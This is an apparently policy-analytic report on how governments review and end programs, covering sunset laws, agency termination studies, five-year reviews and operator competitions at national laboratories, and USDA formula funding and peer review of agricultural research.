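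The timing of sunset laws may explain some of the estimated effect. Most states that adopted them did so between 1976 and 1982, which left few others for comparison, and the oil boom, the decline of heavy industry and the farm crisis then affected states very differently. This is consistent with the study's own checks, in which the average effect became meaningfully smaller when the researchers removed poorly matched states, and some groups of states had small or even negative effects.

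Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which has published in favor of sunset laws. The study gives stronger evidence that the benefits come early and then fade than that they are near 27%. The fading fits what many states experienced, and it explains why Quandt recommends staggered waves of intensive reviews and a vote on every renewal.

### Are agencies hard to kill?

Reformers wanted sunset laws because they believed that government agencies are almost never shut down. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested this idea in a 1976 book, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* Of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923, 27 (about 15%) had disappeared by 1973.

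By contrast, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that about 60% of the agencies the federal government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. Both studies covered about 50 years of the same government, so their very different results come mainly from which agencies they counted and what they counted as a death.

Kaufman began with organizations that already existed in 1923. Some dated back to the early republic, and many did work that any government needs. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, note that Kaufman admitted the selection was heavily biased toward continuity. His method also missed any agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his data included those that were abolished early. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, where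 agencies may be safer than independent commissions.

Kaufman and Lewis also defined an agency's death differently. Kaufman treated an organization as alive if it kept a continuous identity, even under a new name or in a new department. Lewis did not count a simple name change or the transfer of a whole agency as a death either, but he did count an agency as dead if it lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, even if many of the same people carried on with much of the same work.

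Congress closed three agencies in 1995. All three count as terminated under Lewis's definition, but only the Bureau of Mines came close to what most people would mean by abolishing an agency. Congress ended most of the bureau's functions, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The National Biological Service ended as a separate agency, but most of its staff moved to the US Geological Survey. Congress replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railroads and trucking, with a Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work.

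*Organizational Demography* describes an even broader definition that some scholars use, in which a new name alone can mark the end of the old agency because the renaming reflects politicians' decision to change the agency. Glor (2013), a review of 33 studies of how often organizations die, found that American federal agencies had the highest average death rate of the groups it compared, above private companies. Broad definitions of death help explain this surprising result. A government can abolish an agency in a reorganization and still continue all of its work, which a bankrupt company cannot do.

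Lewis's article says that 251 of 426 agencies, "or 62%", had ended, while The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives 59% for the same numbers. Dividing 251 by 426 gives 58.9%, so the 62% appears to be a mistake. A later, corrected version of the data leaves out agencies that were meant to be temporary, and in that version 227 of 398 agencies, or 57%, had ended.

Whichever figure one uses, many of the agencies were still young in 1997, so more of them will have ended since. Lewis's data imply that about 4% of agencies ended in a typical year without any general sunset law. At that rate, about a third would end within ten years. The 13% that the states abolished is small by comparison. The comparison is rough, because Lewis counted many reorganizations as endings and state licensing boards are not much like federal agencies. Still, judging how many agencies a sunset law ended requires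 an estimate of how many would have ended anyway.

### What puts an agency at risk

Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination was about two-thirds higher when the sitting president came from a different party from the president under whom the agency began. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House, and was about two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government. Agencies that Congress created by law faced about half the risk of those that the executive branch set up.

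The party that created an agency can also close it. Boin and colleagues studied 63 federal organizations from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that 54% lasted no more than 12 years. Democrats had created these organizations, and Democratic presidents and Congresses closed 83% of those that ended. Some had existed to relieve the unemployment and poverty of the 1930s and lost their purpose when the economy recovered.

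Of the 63 organizations, 11 had a sunset clause, which Boin and colleagues defined as a cutoff date or a fixed budget. Those 11 lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 years for the rest. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found no statistically significant link between a sunset clause and how long an organization lasted.

The study's main estimate is that a sunset clause raised the yearly risk of termination by nearly 80%, but with only 11 cases, the true effect could be anything from a small reduction to a quadrupling. Lewis's larger study included a similar measure, for agencies that were temporary by design, and their yearly risk was about 3.7 times that of other agencies. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that planning for an agency to end makes it more likely to end but does not guarantee it.

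Boin and colleagues suggest several ways an organization can outlive its expiry date. Its staff may work harder to prove they are indispensable, or may find a new mission in time. The date may also protect the organization for a while, because its opponents see little point in attacking something that is about to disappear. If so, a sunset clause could reduce scrutiny in the years before a renewal, when overseers should be collecting evidence.

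### Why the risk peaks around year five

In the 1960s, the economist Anthony Downs proposed that a new agency is most vulnerable at the start and becomes safer every year as it gains allies. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, thought this was wrong, because politicians need time to find out whether an agency is any good.

In their model, an agency occasionally does something damaging, such as bungling a task or defying the politicians who created it. Politicians know how often this happens at an average agency, but not how often it will happen at a new one. Because closing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible, they have a reason to wait for more evidence before doing it.

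The model compares an agency's record with the average. In a slightly simplified form, its excess losses at age *t* are

S(t) = L(t) − λt

where L(t) is the total loss the agency has caused so far and λ is the yearly loss from an average agency. Politicians close the agency the first time S(t) rises above a threshold, which is the cost of closing it plus the value of waiting to learn more. Suppose an average agency has one serious failure every ten years, and a new one has had three by its fifth birthday. Politicians would have expected half a failure by then, so the excess is two and a half. If the threshold is two, they will already have closed it.

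Under this rule, hardly any agencies close at first, because even a bad one needs time to build up a record. The risk of closure then rises as the worst agencies' records cross the threshold. It falls later because most of the bad agencies have closed, and some agencies never cross the threshold.

Carpenter and Lewis tested the model on the 398 agencies in the corrected data. The yearly risk of termination peaked at about five years and then declined. There was another bump at 28 years, but it may mean little because few agencies in the data were that old. Their models included changes of party control, which could also have produced the five-year peak, since an agency's opponents take a few years to win power. They could not rule out that the peak occurred because running costs rise as an agency grows.

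They also found that agencies were less likely to close when the government had a large deficit, even though politicians usually say they are closing an agency to save money. Closing one costs money up front, for severance pay, relocation and deals with the agency's supporters, and there may be no savings later if its duties continue.

The five-year peak gives legislators a rough guide for setting a first expiry date. Two years is too soon for most bad agencies' failures to show. With a 12-year interval, which is usual in Texas, a bad agency may have been failing for a long time before its first review and will have had time to find allies. The best interval depends on how quickly failures become visible, though, and five years is only the average for a wide range of federal agencies, from foreign aid offices to farm programs.

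## Five-year reviews of national laboratories

The US government must decide at least every five years whether it still needs most of its national laboratories. Five years is also the age at which federal agencies are most likely to end. The government almost always decides to keep a laboratory, but it is much more willing to change the organization that runs it. Los Alamos, for example, has had three operators since 2000.

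### Who owns a laboratory and who runs it

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, some of which date from the Manhattan Project. It runs one with its own employees and hires a university, a company, a nonprofit or a partnership of these to run each of the other 16 under a "management and operating contract". The government provides most of the money and decides what the laboratory should work on, while the operator employs the scientists and decides how to do the work. The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015), which the department set up on Congress's orders, reported that the 17 laboratories employed over 55,000 people and had a combined budget of $14.3 billion in 2014.

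In law, each of the 16 is a "federally funded research and development center". Gallo (2026), in the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 such centers, including 16 sponsored by the Energy Department and 10 by the Pentagon. A center is supposed to meet a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. Federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to its staff, which makes it easier to recruit scientists. A center also gets unusual access to government and company secrets. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its position to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

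Reviewers of a national laboratory can assess whether the government needs it, whether its operator runs it well, or whether its science is good. The answers can differ, since a badly run laboratory may do excellent work that nobody else can do. Different people answer these questions at different times.

| Question | Who answers it | When | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the laboratory needed? | Head of the sponsoring agency | At least every five years | Another agency takes it over, or it closes |
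| Is the operator good? | The Energy Department | Every year | A smaller fee, and possibly a new operator |
| Is the science good? | The offices that fund it, often with outside scientists | Varies by program | Lower grades or less research money |

### The review of need

The agency that sponsors a center must have a written agreement with it. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, the agreement lasts at most five years, and the agency can renew it any number of times for up to five years each. The agreement or the agency's policies must also explain how the center would close in an orderly way and what would happen to its assets.

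Before each extension, the agency must review its use of the center and its need for it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-4 Reviewing FFRDC's* (2026) lists what the review should cover:

- whether the agency still has the technical needs that the center serves, and how large they are;
- whether anyone else could meet those needs;
- how efficiently and effectively the center meets them, and whether it has stayed objective, independent and up to date in its field;
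- whether its management keeps the operation cost-effective;
- whether it still meets the legal criteria for a center.

The head of the agency then decides whether to keep sponsoring the center. If the agency decides to stop, it must give other agencies that use the center a chance to take over as sponsor. If none does, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-5 Terminating an FFRDC* requires the agency to phase the center out. Since February 2026 the Pentagon has used a rewritten version of these rules, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The rewrite keeps the sections on reviewing and terminating centers but renumbers them, according to Crowell & Moring's *far part 35 crosswalk*.

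The five-year review is a form of renewable consent. On paper its default is strict, because the agreement expires if the agency does nothing. But the official who approves renewal heads the agency that depends on the center. The Secretary of Defense is in a similar position when certifying a weapon after a critical cost breach, though that certification at least goes to Congress. The acquisition rules do not require an agency to publish its review of a center or show it to anyone except the center's other sponsors.

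Agencies do not always fully follow the rules. NASA's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had not assessed possible competitors for the contract to run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, its only federally funded research and development center, although the regulation required it. According to Gallo, the inspector general concluded that NASA could not tell whether it was getting the best value.

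### Annual grades and fees

The Energy Department reviews how well operators run the laboratories much more often than it reviews whether the laboratories are needed. Its Office of Science, which oversees ten of the laboratories, gives each operator letter grades on eight goals every year. Three of the goals concern research and five concern management, including safety, security and the upkeep of buildings. A B+ means the operator met expectations. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that oversees the three weapons laboratories, uses ratings from "unsatisfactory" to "excellent". These grades and ratings help determine how much of the available fee the operator receives.

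The fee is small compared with a laboratory's budget, but it is most of what an operator can earn from the contract. In 2015 the commission reported that the available fee averaged 1.76% of what the department paid a laboratory. At Los Alamos it was 3.17%, or $63.4 million. Its operator received about a tenth of the fee available for 2014, because a drum of radioactive waste that the laboratory had packed burst and contaminated an underground repository.

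The commission nevertheless wanted to replace these incentive fees with fixed ones. It argued that universities and companies should run laboratories mainly for public service, reputation or access to talented staff, and that grading encouraged operators to tick boxes. Its main example was the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where NASA had switched to a fixed fee about six years earlier. Staff there thought the change had reduced bureaucracy, and said the prospect of more research money from NASA was the real incentive to do well.

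The laboratory's approval is weak evidence that its work did not suffer, because people usually prefer not to be graded and its director, Charles Elachi, was one of the nine commissioners. But the watchdog group POGO, which opposed much of the commission's report, also supported ending incentive fees. The department can punish an operator quickly by cutting its annual fee, as it did at Los Alamos, but it needs a stronger threat for an operator that keeps failing.

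### Competition for the contract

The Energy Department's stronger threat is to open a laboratory's contract to other bidders. For decades it rarely did this. From fiscal year 1998 to 2009, Congress required a competition for every one of the department's laboratory contracts unless the secretary waived the requirement and sent the appropriations committees a detailed justification. In December 2009 the department adopted a policy of deciding case by case, with a stated preference for competition, and Congress dropped the requirement. The department now generally holds a competition when an operator performs badly, good alternatives exist, it sees a chance to lower costs or improve the work, or it wants to change a laboratory's mission.

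Congress's change to the default seems to have affected how often laboratories changed operators. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) and an older list together record 14 changes of operator at Energy Department laboratories since 1998. Ten took effect in the 12 fiscal years when the secretary had to justify avoiding a competition, and four in the 16 years since. Some of the decline may have happened because the first round of competitions had already removed the weakest operators.

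Several changes of operator were also smaller than they look. In 2007, Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, passed from the University of Chicago to UChicago Argonne, a company affiliated with the university.

It is not clear how much competition improves a laboratory. A 2003 panel argued that competition "imposes discipline" in a way that oversight alone does not. But by 2009, after a decade of results, the department thought that most new operators had performed no better than the old ones, and that any improvements might have happened anyway. Each competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost a bidder between $3 million and $5 million.

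The department's comparison of new operators with old ones cannot show one possible benefit. An operator that knows it could lose its contract may work harder and keep it. But a laboratory can also improve a good deal without a new operator. The 2015 commission singled out Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest, whose relations with the department had become much better over the previous decade. Neither had changed operators in that time, and Pacific Northwest has worked under the same contract since 1964.

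### How often a center is closed

If reviews of need were a serious test, some centers would fail. The National Science Foundation keeps the government's master list of centers and records those that have left it. Its *Annotated List of 36 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* covers departures from 1968 to 2001. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2016) and the 2026 list cover later departures. The table leaves out centers that changed their names, merged with other centers or were directly replaced.

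| Years | Education centers that lost their status | Other centers that lost their status |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1983 | 32 | 15 |
| 1984–2001 | 0 | 8 |
| 2002–February 2026 | 0 | 2 |

The total of 57 looks high partly because more than half were education centers that left the list between 1969 and 1972. Of those, 27 left at the end of fiscal year 1972, just as a new National Institute of Education was taking over federal education research. Their removal looks much more like one administrative decision than 27 separate findings that a center was no longer needed.

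An organization can also lose the status without closing. The lists describe only two of the 57 as closed: the Cambridge Electron Accelerator in Massachusetts, which shut in 1974 as larger machines were overtaking it, and an energy technology center, which closed in 1995. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory left the list in 1978 and is still a major Navy contractor. The Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, which studied survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, left in 1975, when a joint Japanese-American foundation took over its research.

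The lists seldom give reasons, so it is unclear how many of these departures came from a review. The dates suggest few did. The government issued its present policy on the centers in 1984 and wrote it into the acquisition rules in 1990, but 47 of the 57 had gone by then.

Since 2002 there have been about 40 centers at any time. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* notes that agencies in practice review their need for each one at least every five years, which implies at least about 190 reviews. Only two centers lost their status outright in that period, or about one for every hundred reviews, whereas Texas abolished an agency or program outright after about 7% of its sunset reviews. One of the two centers served the federal courts, and the other ran the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, which kept working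 under a new operator until it collapsed in 2020. No Energy Department laboratory has lost its status since 1999.

The reviews have clearly done little to reduce the number of centers, but this record does not prove that they are a formality. The government may need nearly all of its centers, and a manager who expects a review may drop weak work beforehand.

Congress limits the Pentagon's centers more directly. Every year since 1993 it has barred the department from creating new ones, and it also caps the staff years the department can buy from existing centers. Defense officials told GAO that the cap significantly constrained them and that some work had to wait for later years. Under a cap, the department has to choose between uses of a center, but no one has to declare the center unnecessary.

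### Three operators at Los Alamos

The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 until 2006. In 2000 two of the laboratory's computer hard drives went missing. In 2004 officials shut the laboratory down after an apparent loss of classified disks and an accident in which a laser partly blinded a student. The shutdown lasted seven months and cost $370 million. Investigators later concluded that the disks reported missing in 2004 had never existed, though they blamed the laboratory's poor record-keeping for the confusion.

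The department had already decided in 2003 to open the contract to competition. The winner, Los Alamos National Security, was a partnership between the University of California and several companies, including the engineering firm Bechtel. It took over in June 2006. The department hoped the partnership would combine scientific expertise with corporate discipline.

Problems continued, including the waste drum and injuries to nine workers during routine maintenance at an electrical substation. In June 2018 the department awarded the contract to Triad National Security, a partnership of the research nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Reporters asked how much would change, since the University of California had been one of the managers all along.

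The university survived partly because few organizations know how to run a nuclear weapons laboratory, so the same ones appear in most bids. The workforce stays when the operator changes, which protects the research but may also preserve bad habits. The department can replace only the operator and its senior managers.

Even this limited remedy depends on the government owning the buildings, equipment and nuclear materials, which lets the department remove an operator without stopping the research. A frontier AI company owns its models and owns or rents its computers, so a government that lost confidence in the company's managers could not simply give the work to another company.

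### The 2015 commission

Congress ordered the commission's review in a 2014 spending law. Its nine members met monthly for a year, visited all 17 laboratories, heard 85 witnesses and drew on interviews at more than 100 offices inside and outside government. All nine agreed on 36 recommendations. They knew the subject well, but some had an interest in the outcome. Besides Elachi, the members included Wanda Austin, who headed the nonprofit that operates one of the Pentagon's largest centers.

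The commission thought the research was good and the laboratories were worth their cost. It traced many of their problems to "broken trust", for which it blamed both the laboratories and the department. Some laboratories hid their dealings with Congress and other agencies, told the department about problems too late, and quietly started programs to establish themselves in new fields. The department responded by controlling details. In 2014 it received its money for nuclear weapons work as a single appropriation, but Congress and officials divided this into 1,278 separately controlled amounts before it reached the laboratories and other sites. Moving a large sum between the main categories needed approval from Congress, which took three to six months.

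The commission recommended that the department decide what a laboratory should achieve and let the operator decide how. A laboratory that was open about its plans and performed well would get more freedom, but would face closer control if it abused that freedom. After a failure at one laboratory, the department would punish only that laboratory instead of imposing new rules on all 17.

The commission also complained about how often the laboratories were reviewed. It counted more than 50 commissions, panels and studies over four decades. They had made similar criticisms and recommendations, and none had led to comprehensive change. Many had been asked, in effect, whether the laboratories should exist at all. The commission wanted Congress to replace these reviews with a comprehensive review at fixed intervals.

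The commission also called for a standing body to track what happened to its recommendations and advise Congress on new questions. A few experienced people could do this part-time with a small staff, perhaps at the National Academies, which advise the government on science. It suggested a sunset provision, so that someone would periodically reconsider whether the body itself was useful.

This proposal addresses a real weakness. Each temporary panel dissolved after delivering its report, and nobody was responsible for checking a year later what the department had done about it. But the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Task Force comments on the Final Report of the Commission* (2016) recommended a much less independent version, made up of the department's three under secretaries and reporting to the secretary. Two of the three were responsible for most of the laboratories, so they would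 have had the power to make changes but also a strong incentive to judge their own progress favorably.

The advisers endorsed the report as a whole, but they thought the commission had never directly addressed whether the network was too big, too small or about right, though Congress had asked it about the size of the laboratories. They would have found its conclusions more convincing if it had compared the present system with quite different ways of organizing the work. Even in this unusually thorough review, the commission mostly took the need for the laboratories as given.

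### The case for more oversight

POGO's *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* accepted that red tape might be hurting some laboratories but argued that the three weapons laboratories needed firm supervision. Those three had incurred two-thirds of the laboratory system's financial penalties over the previous 20 years. Livermore alone had been fined more than $81 million. Sandia had repeatedly and illegally used public money to lobby the government, and a senator had cited 76 thefts at Los Alamos in 2015.

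POGO particularly objected to the advice to rely on assessments by the laboratories themselves and by the department's on-site offices. It said outside auditors had repeatedly found waste, fraud and abuse that the site offices had missed.

The penalties are weaker evidence than they first appear, partly because the weapons laboratories are far larger than most of the others and had about 45% of the system's budget in 2014. Per dollar of budget, they incurred roughly two and a half times the penalties of the other laboratories. That difference is still large, but the weapons laboratories also handle plutonium, explosives and secrets, so they have more ways to break serious rules.

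The commission found that burdensome and duplicate inspections were most common at these same three laboratories. The commission's supporters could argue that heavy inspection had failed to prevent the violations, and POGO could reply that the violations were known only because of inspections. Counting penalties cannot settle this disagreement, because the number depends on both how often a laboratory breaks the rules and how closely inspectors look.

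The commission and POGO disagreed less about dangerous work than POGO's article implies. The commission wanted to let laboratories follow ordinary federal, state and industry standards instead of the department's own, but only for work that was unclassified, non-nuclear and not highly hazardous. It also wanted someone to verify local assessments. POGO's argument is strongest on verification, because a site office that works beside an operator every day may come to see problems the way the operator does. An outside auditor is a useful check on that, even if some inspections overlap.

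### What has changed since 2015

Since 2002, the department has been shifting from approving individual transactions to checking the systems that operators use to monitor themselves. These "contractor assurance systems" collect data on matters such as safety, finance and staffing. If a system is reliable, the site office can concentrate on high-risk work, and some offices had halved their staff by 2015. But an earlier panel had warned that the systems varied in quality and that the department needed to verify whether each could detect problems before they occurred.

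Gallo reports mixed progress in the department's contract management, which GAO has listed as a high-risk area since the early 1990s. In 2009, GAO narrowed the listing to major contracts and projects in two parts of the department, one of which runs the weapons laboratories. Both parts were still on the list in 2025, when GAO noted some improvement but wanted better workforce planning and closer monitoring of construction costs and delays.

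Since the commission reported, the department has closed no laboratories, but four have changed operators: Sandia in 2017, Los Alamos in 2018, Savannah River in 2020 and Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, in 2025. A 2024 government report put the average age of the department's laboratories at 46 years, close to the end of their facilities' planned life, and nearly 40% of the department's facilities were substandard or inadequate for its mission. Successive reviews have confirmed that the government needs these laboratories, but favorable reviews do not require anyone to fund repairs.

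Oversight of the Pentagon's centers has an even more basic gap. GAO found in 2022 that the office responsible for the whole program did not have yearly information on how well the centers performed. It recommended that the Pentagon require the parts of the military that sponsor centers to provide this information every year. In May 2026 Gallo still listed that requirement as an option for Congress. Another option Gallo suggested was to make agencies have independent experts periodically assess whether each center's skills still matched the agency's needs, how good its work was, and how well the agency oversaw it.

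## Formula funding and scientific review in agricultural research

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) pays for research in three main ways. Under **formula funding**, it divides money among state institutions by a rule Congress wrote into law. For competitive grants, scientists submit proposals and USDA funds the ones that review panels rank highest. USDA also employs scientists directly through its own research agency, the Agricultural Research Service (ARS). In fiscal year 2024, Congress provided about $1.8 billion for ARS, $445 million for the main competitive program and $265 million for the main formula program.

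Agricultural research is a standing program regardless of how USDA funds it. Pests and diseases adapt to each new crop variety, so breeders must keep developing new ones, and some of their best work only keeps harvests from falling.

### The Hatch Act formula

The Hatch Act of 1887 gave each state $15,000 a year for an agricultural experiment station, usually attached to a public college. The stations still exist. Under the act as amended, each state first receives the amount it got in 1955, and USDA divides any money above that level by formula.

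| Share of the added money | How USDA divides it |
|---|---|
| 20% | Equally among the states |
| At least 52% | Half by share of the country's rural population, half by share of its farm population |
| At least 25% | For research that stations carry out with partners on problems affecting more than one state |
| 3% | Kept by USDA for administration |

Suppose Congress adds $100 million, and a state has 2% of the country's rural people and 4% of its farm people. The act counts 54 "states", including the District of Columbia and three territories, so each state's equal share is about $0.37 million. The state also gets $0.52 million for its rural population and $1.04 million for its farm population. These amounts total about $1.9 million regardless of the quality of the station's work, and the state may also receive money for multistate research.

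The act attaches conditions to the money. A state must match its allotment dollar for dollar from non-federal funds. If it falls short, USDA withholds the difference and gives it to states that met the requirement. A state that cuts its own support because federal money went up loses the same amount of federal money the following year. Stations report their spending every December, and a state must replace any money its station loses or misuses before it can receive more.

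A 1998 law, the Agricultural Research, Extension, and Education Reform Act, added checks on the research itself. Each state now needs a plan of work approved by the Secretary of Agriculture. The plan summarizes the projects, describes the state's matching funds, and explains how the state will meet its quotas for multistate work and for combining research with advice to farmers. Multistate research must also go through scientific peer review. For other work, the colleges must set up and run their own merit review.

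### Permanent authority and the farm bill

Congress votes money for the Hatch Act program and ARS every year but never has to renew them, because neither has an end date. The main competitive program, the Agriculture and Food Research Initiative, depends on the farm bill, which Congress tries to rewrite about every five years and which also covers crop subsidies, conservation and food aid. The 2018 farm bill authorized money for the initiative only through 2023, and Congress has since relied on extensions.

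Congress can still fund a program after its authorization expires, but programs that get their money from the farm bill itself are at greater risk of stopping. When Congress extended the 2008 farm bill for a year instead of replacing it, the extension left out money for a fruit and vegetable research program. The program got none for fiscal year 2013, although no reviewer had found anything wrong with it.

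The farm bill's delays usually have little to do with research. In August 2026, the Senate Agriculture Committee failed to get a majority for a new five-year bill because of a dispute over nutrition programs (Heller, 2026, *Senate farm bill stumbles in committee*). The committee approved a version in September, opening the way to negotiations with the House (Martin, 2026, *Farm Bill Advances After Senate Committee Vote*). By December 7, congressional leaders had reached a bipartisan compromise, but Congress had not yet passed it (Bergmeier, 2026, *Farm Bill 2.0 could arrive by Christmas*).

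### The five-year cycle at ARS

The Agricultural Research Service (ARS) organizes its work into national programs on subjects such as animal health, soil and food safety. Its *Panel Chair Orientation*, a presentation for the scientists who lead its reviews, describes a five-year cycle. Agency managers first set priorities with Congress, other parts of government, and farmers, companies and other users of the research. They turn the priorities into an action plan and assign objectives to research teams. Each team writes a project plan, which a panel of outside scientists reviews before the work goes ahead. Teams report on their progress, and at the end of the cycle another panel assesses the whole program.

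The law requires a panel to verify at least once every five years that each of USDA's research activities "has scientific merit and relevance" (govinfo). Before 1999, the area offices of USDA's Agricultural Research Service (ARS) arranged reviews separately, using three or more reviewers for each plan, some of them from inside the agency. Agres's *NAS Faults Peer Review At USDA* describes a National Academy of Sciences report from when ARS's budget was $500 million a year, which found that ARS scientists and staff disagreed about the purpose of peer review. ARS now runs the reviews from one central office.

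A panel usually has three to eight members, who discuss each plan for about half an hour. They ask whether the methods are adequate, whether the project is likely to succeed, and whether the results would matter. They do not choose the objectives, rank the plans or decide on funding. After the discussion, each member votes anonymously on how much revision the plan needs. A plan fails if its average score corresponds to "major revision" or "not feasible". The team can revise it, and the same panel reviews it again about 12 weeks later.

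The assessment at the end of the cycle is much less detailed. The Agricultural Research Service's *Assessment of National Program 301* (2005) records that ten scientists met for two days in September 2005 to assess the agency's largest program, which had more than 180 projects. Two eight-hour days would have allowed about five minutes per project. The panel worked from a report on the impacts of selected projects, which could show what the program had achieved but was unlikely to reveal which projects had achieved nothing.

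### How many plans fail

Three reports on the Agricultural Research Service's public list, *Panel Outcome Reports*, together cover 207 plans: the *Fiscal Year 2021 Panel Outcome Report* on crop protection, the *FY 2022 Panel Outcome Report* on food animals and the *FY 2023 Panel Outcome Report* (2024) on plant genetics.

| Program | Plans | Failed first review | Passed second review | Failed twice |
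|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop protection | 57 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Food animals | 28 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Plant genetics | 122 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 207 | 21 | 19 | 2 |

About 10% of the plans failed at first, and about 1% never passed. Ten of the 19 plans that passed on the second attempt went from "major revision" to "no revision required". The reviews may have greatly improved those plans. ARS believes they did, and calls its teams' ability to respond to criticism perhaps the greatest strength of the process.

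At least one panel, chaired by Anuradha Prakash of Chapman University, was less satisfied and failed two of its three plans on protecting crops after harvest. Its reviewers had previously judged proposals for USDA's competitive grants, which generally fund only the top 10–15%, and they thought the ARS plans fell short of that standard. Prakash wrote that the objectives within each plan looked like "a hodge-podge of ideas" and that some scientists seemed to lack the expertise for the work. Both failed plans passed the second time, although she thought some of the improvements were marginal.

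The comparison with grants is a little unfair to ARS. Grant programs reject many good proposals for lack of money, so their rejection rates don't show how many proposals were scientifically weak. But competition gives applicants a strong reason to justify their work, and an ARS team that already has its objectives and salaries has less need to be specific.

ARS will not carry out a plan that fails review twice. Its managers then decide whether to end, reassign or restructure the research, and the review rules don't require them to cut its funding or staff. A panel can therefore stop a badly designed experiment, but not a competent line of research that is no longer worth doing.

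Independent reviewers are also hard to find in a small field. Michael Davis of Ohio State University, who chaired a panel on animal genetics, proposed three reviewers and learned that all three had written papers with the scientists under review. Prakash needed two months to recruit three people.

### Why short reviews mislead

Breeders were experimenting with crosses between inbred lines of corn before 1910, but hybrids did not reach a tenth of the corn land in Iowa until 1936, or in Alabama until 1948. Reviewers in 1920 would have found years of spending and almost no hybrid corn on farms, yet it became one of the most valuable results of American agricultural research.

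Julian Alston, Philip Pardey and colleagues estimated how typical such delays are in *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (2011). They compared research spending since 1890 with farm productivity in 48 states from 1949 to 2002. Productivity here means output relative to all inputs combined, including land, labor, machinery and fertilizer. They tried many possible shapes for the delay and chose one that fitted the data well. In that model, the effect of a year's research spending *k* years later is proportional to

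(k + 1)^9 × 0.7^k

The first factor grows as scientists develop the research and farmers adopt it, and the second shrinks as the research goes out of date. The effect peaks after 24 years. Less than 1% of the total effect comes in the first ten years and about a fifth in the first 20, so a five-year review would cover nearly all of the cost and almost none of the benefit. The smooth curve probably understates early gains, since a variety bred for local soils can bring benefits within a few years, but the typical delay is clearly much longer than any review cycle.

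An extra dollar of state research brought an estimated average of $21 in benefits within the state, or $32 including benefits to other states. The estimated real rate of return was 9% or 10% a year. The usual method would have given roughly twice that, because it assumes that people can reinvest every benefit at the same high rate. These figures are inexact because private companies also improve seeds and machinery, and their contribution is hard to separate. An average also doesn't show whether any particular station deserves its money.

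About a third of the benefits in this estimate went to other states. A state legislature has little reason to pay for research that helps farmers elsewhere. That is a good argument for federal support, but it does not show whether the money should be distributed by formula or by competition.

### Formula funds against competitive grants

In *Do Formula or Competitive Grant Funds Have Greater Impacts on State Agricultural Productivity?* (2006), Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson used yearly data for 48 states from 1970 to 1999. They calculated a stock of past research for each state, then estimated whether a given stock raised productivity more when a larger share of the funding came by formula or when a larger share came from federal grants and contracts.

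Formula money did more for farm productivity than competitive grants, and Huffman and Evenson concluded that moving Hatch funds into such grants would lower productivity. They estimated the return on public agricultural research as a whole at roughly 50–60% a year. That is far above the estimate by Alston and colleagues, partly because Huffman and Evenson assumed that research has its full effect from about its ninth year, and earlier benefits produce a higher rate of return.

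Formula money might work better than grants because a station director who expects money every year can hire a wheat breeder for a whole career and choose problems that local farmers face. Grants often last one to three years, and scientists spend time writing grant proposals, most of which fail.

The comparison has weaknesses, however. States did not receive their mix of funding at random, and those that won many grants may have differed in other ways. The grants and contracts in the data also came from agencies with aims other than farm productivity, such as medical research. Some paid for basic science, whose benefits take longer to appear and spread across state lines, so a study of each state's own productivity will tend to miss them. The results are a reason not to abolish formula funding for the sake of efficiency, but they do not show that competitive grants are a poor way to pay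 for basic research.

### Does stable funding escape accountability?

Critics of formula funding say that a station with guaranteed money has no reason to improve, and they are partly right. A Hatch station must account in detail for how it spends the money, and its state can lose funds if it fails to match them or leaves them unspent for too long. But no rule reduces a state's share because its research was poor. Matching could be a useful check, since it makes the state legislature, which is closer to the farmers than Congress is, decide whether the station is worth paying for. But most states spend well above the required match, so the threat of losing federal money seldom matters.

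Defenders reply that long-term research could not continue if it had to prove its results every year, and the estimated delays support them. Annual tests would also push scientists toward projects that are nearly finished, such as trials of existing varieties, and away from the work that future varieties depend on. But this is an argument against demanding early benefits. Long before year 24, reviewers can check whether an experiment is well designed, whether the team carried it out and published the results, and whether farmers still have the problem it addresses. The defense is also weaker when the delay is shorter, so it would offer little support to a frontier AI company, whose new models have visible effects within months.

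ARS's reviews assess research design fairly well. Choosing between competent lines of research is harder, and the agency leaves that choice mostly to the managers who assigned the objectives.

### Changes at USDA in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 USDA dismissed nearly 6,000 probationary employees, including ARS scientists. In March a federal employment board ordered the department to take them back temporarily. More than 15,000 employees across the department then accepted offers to resign.

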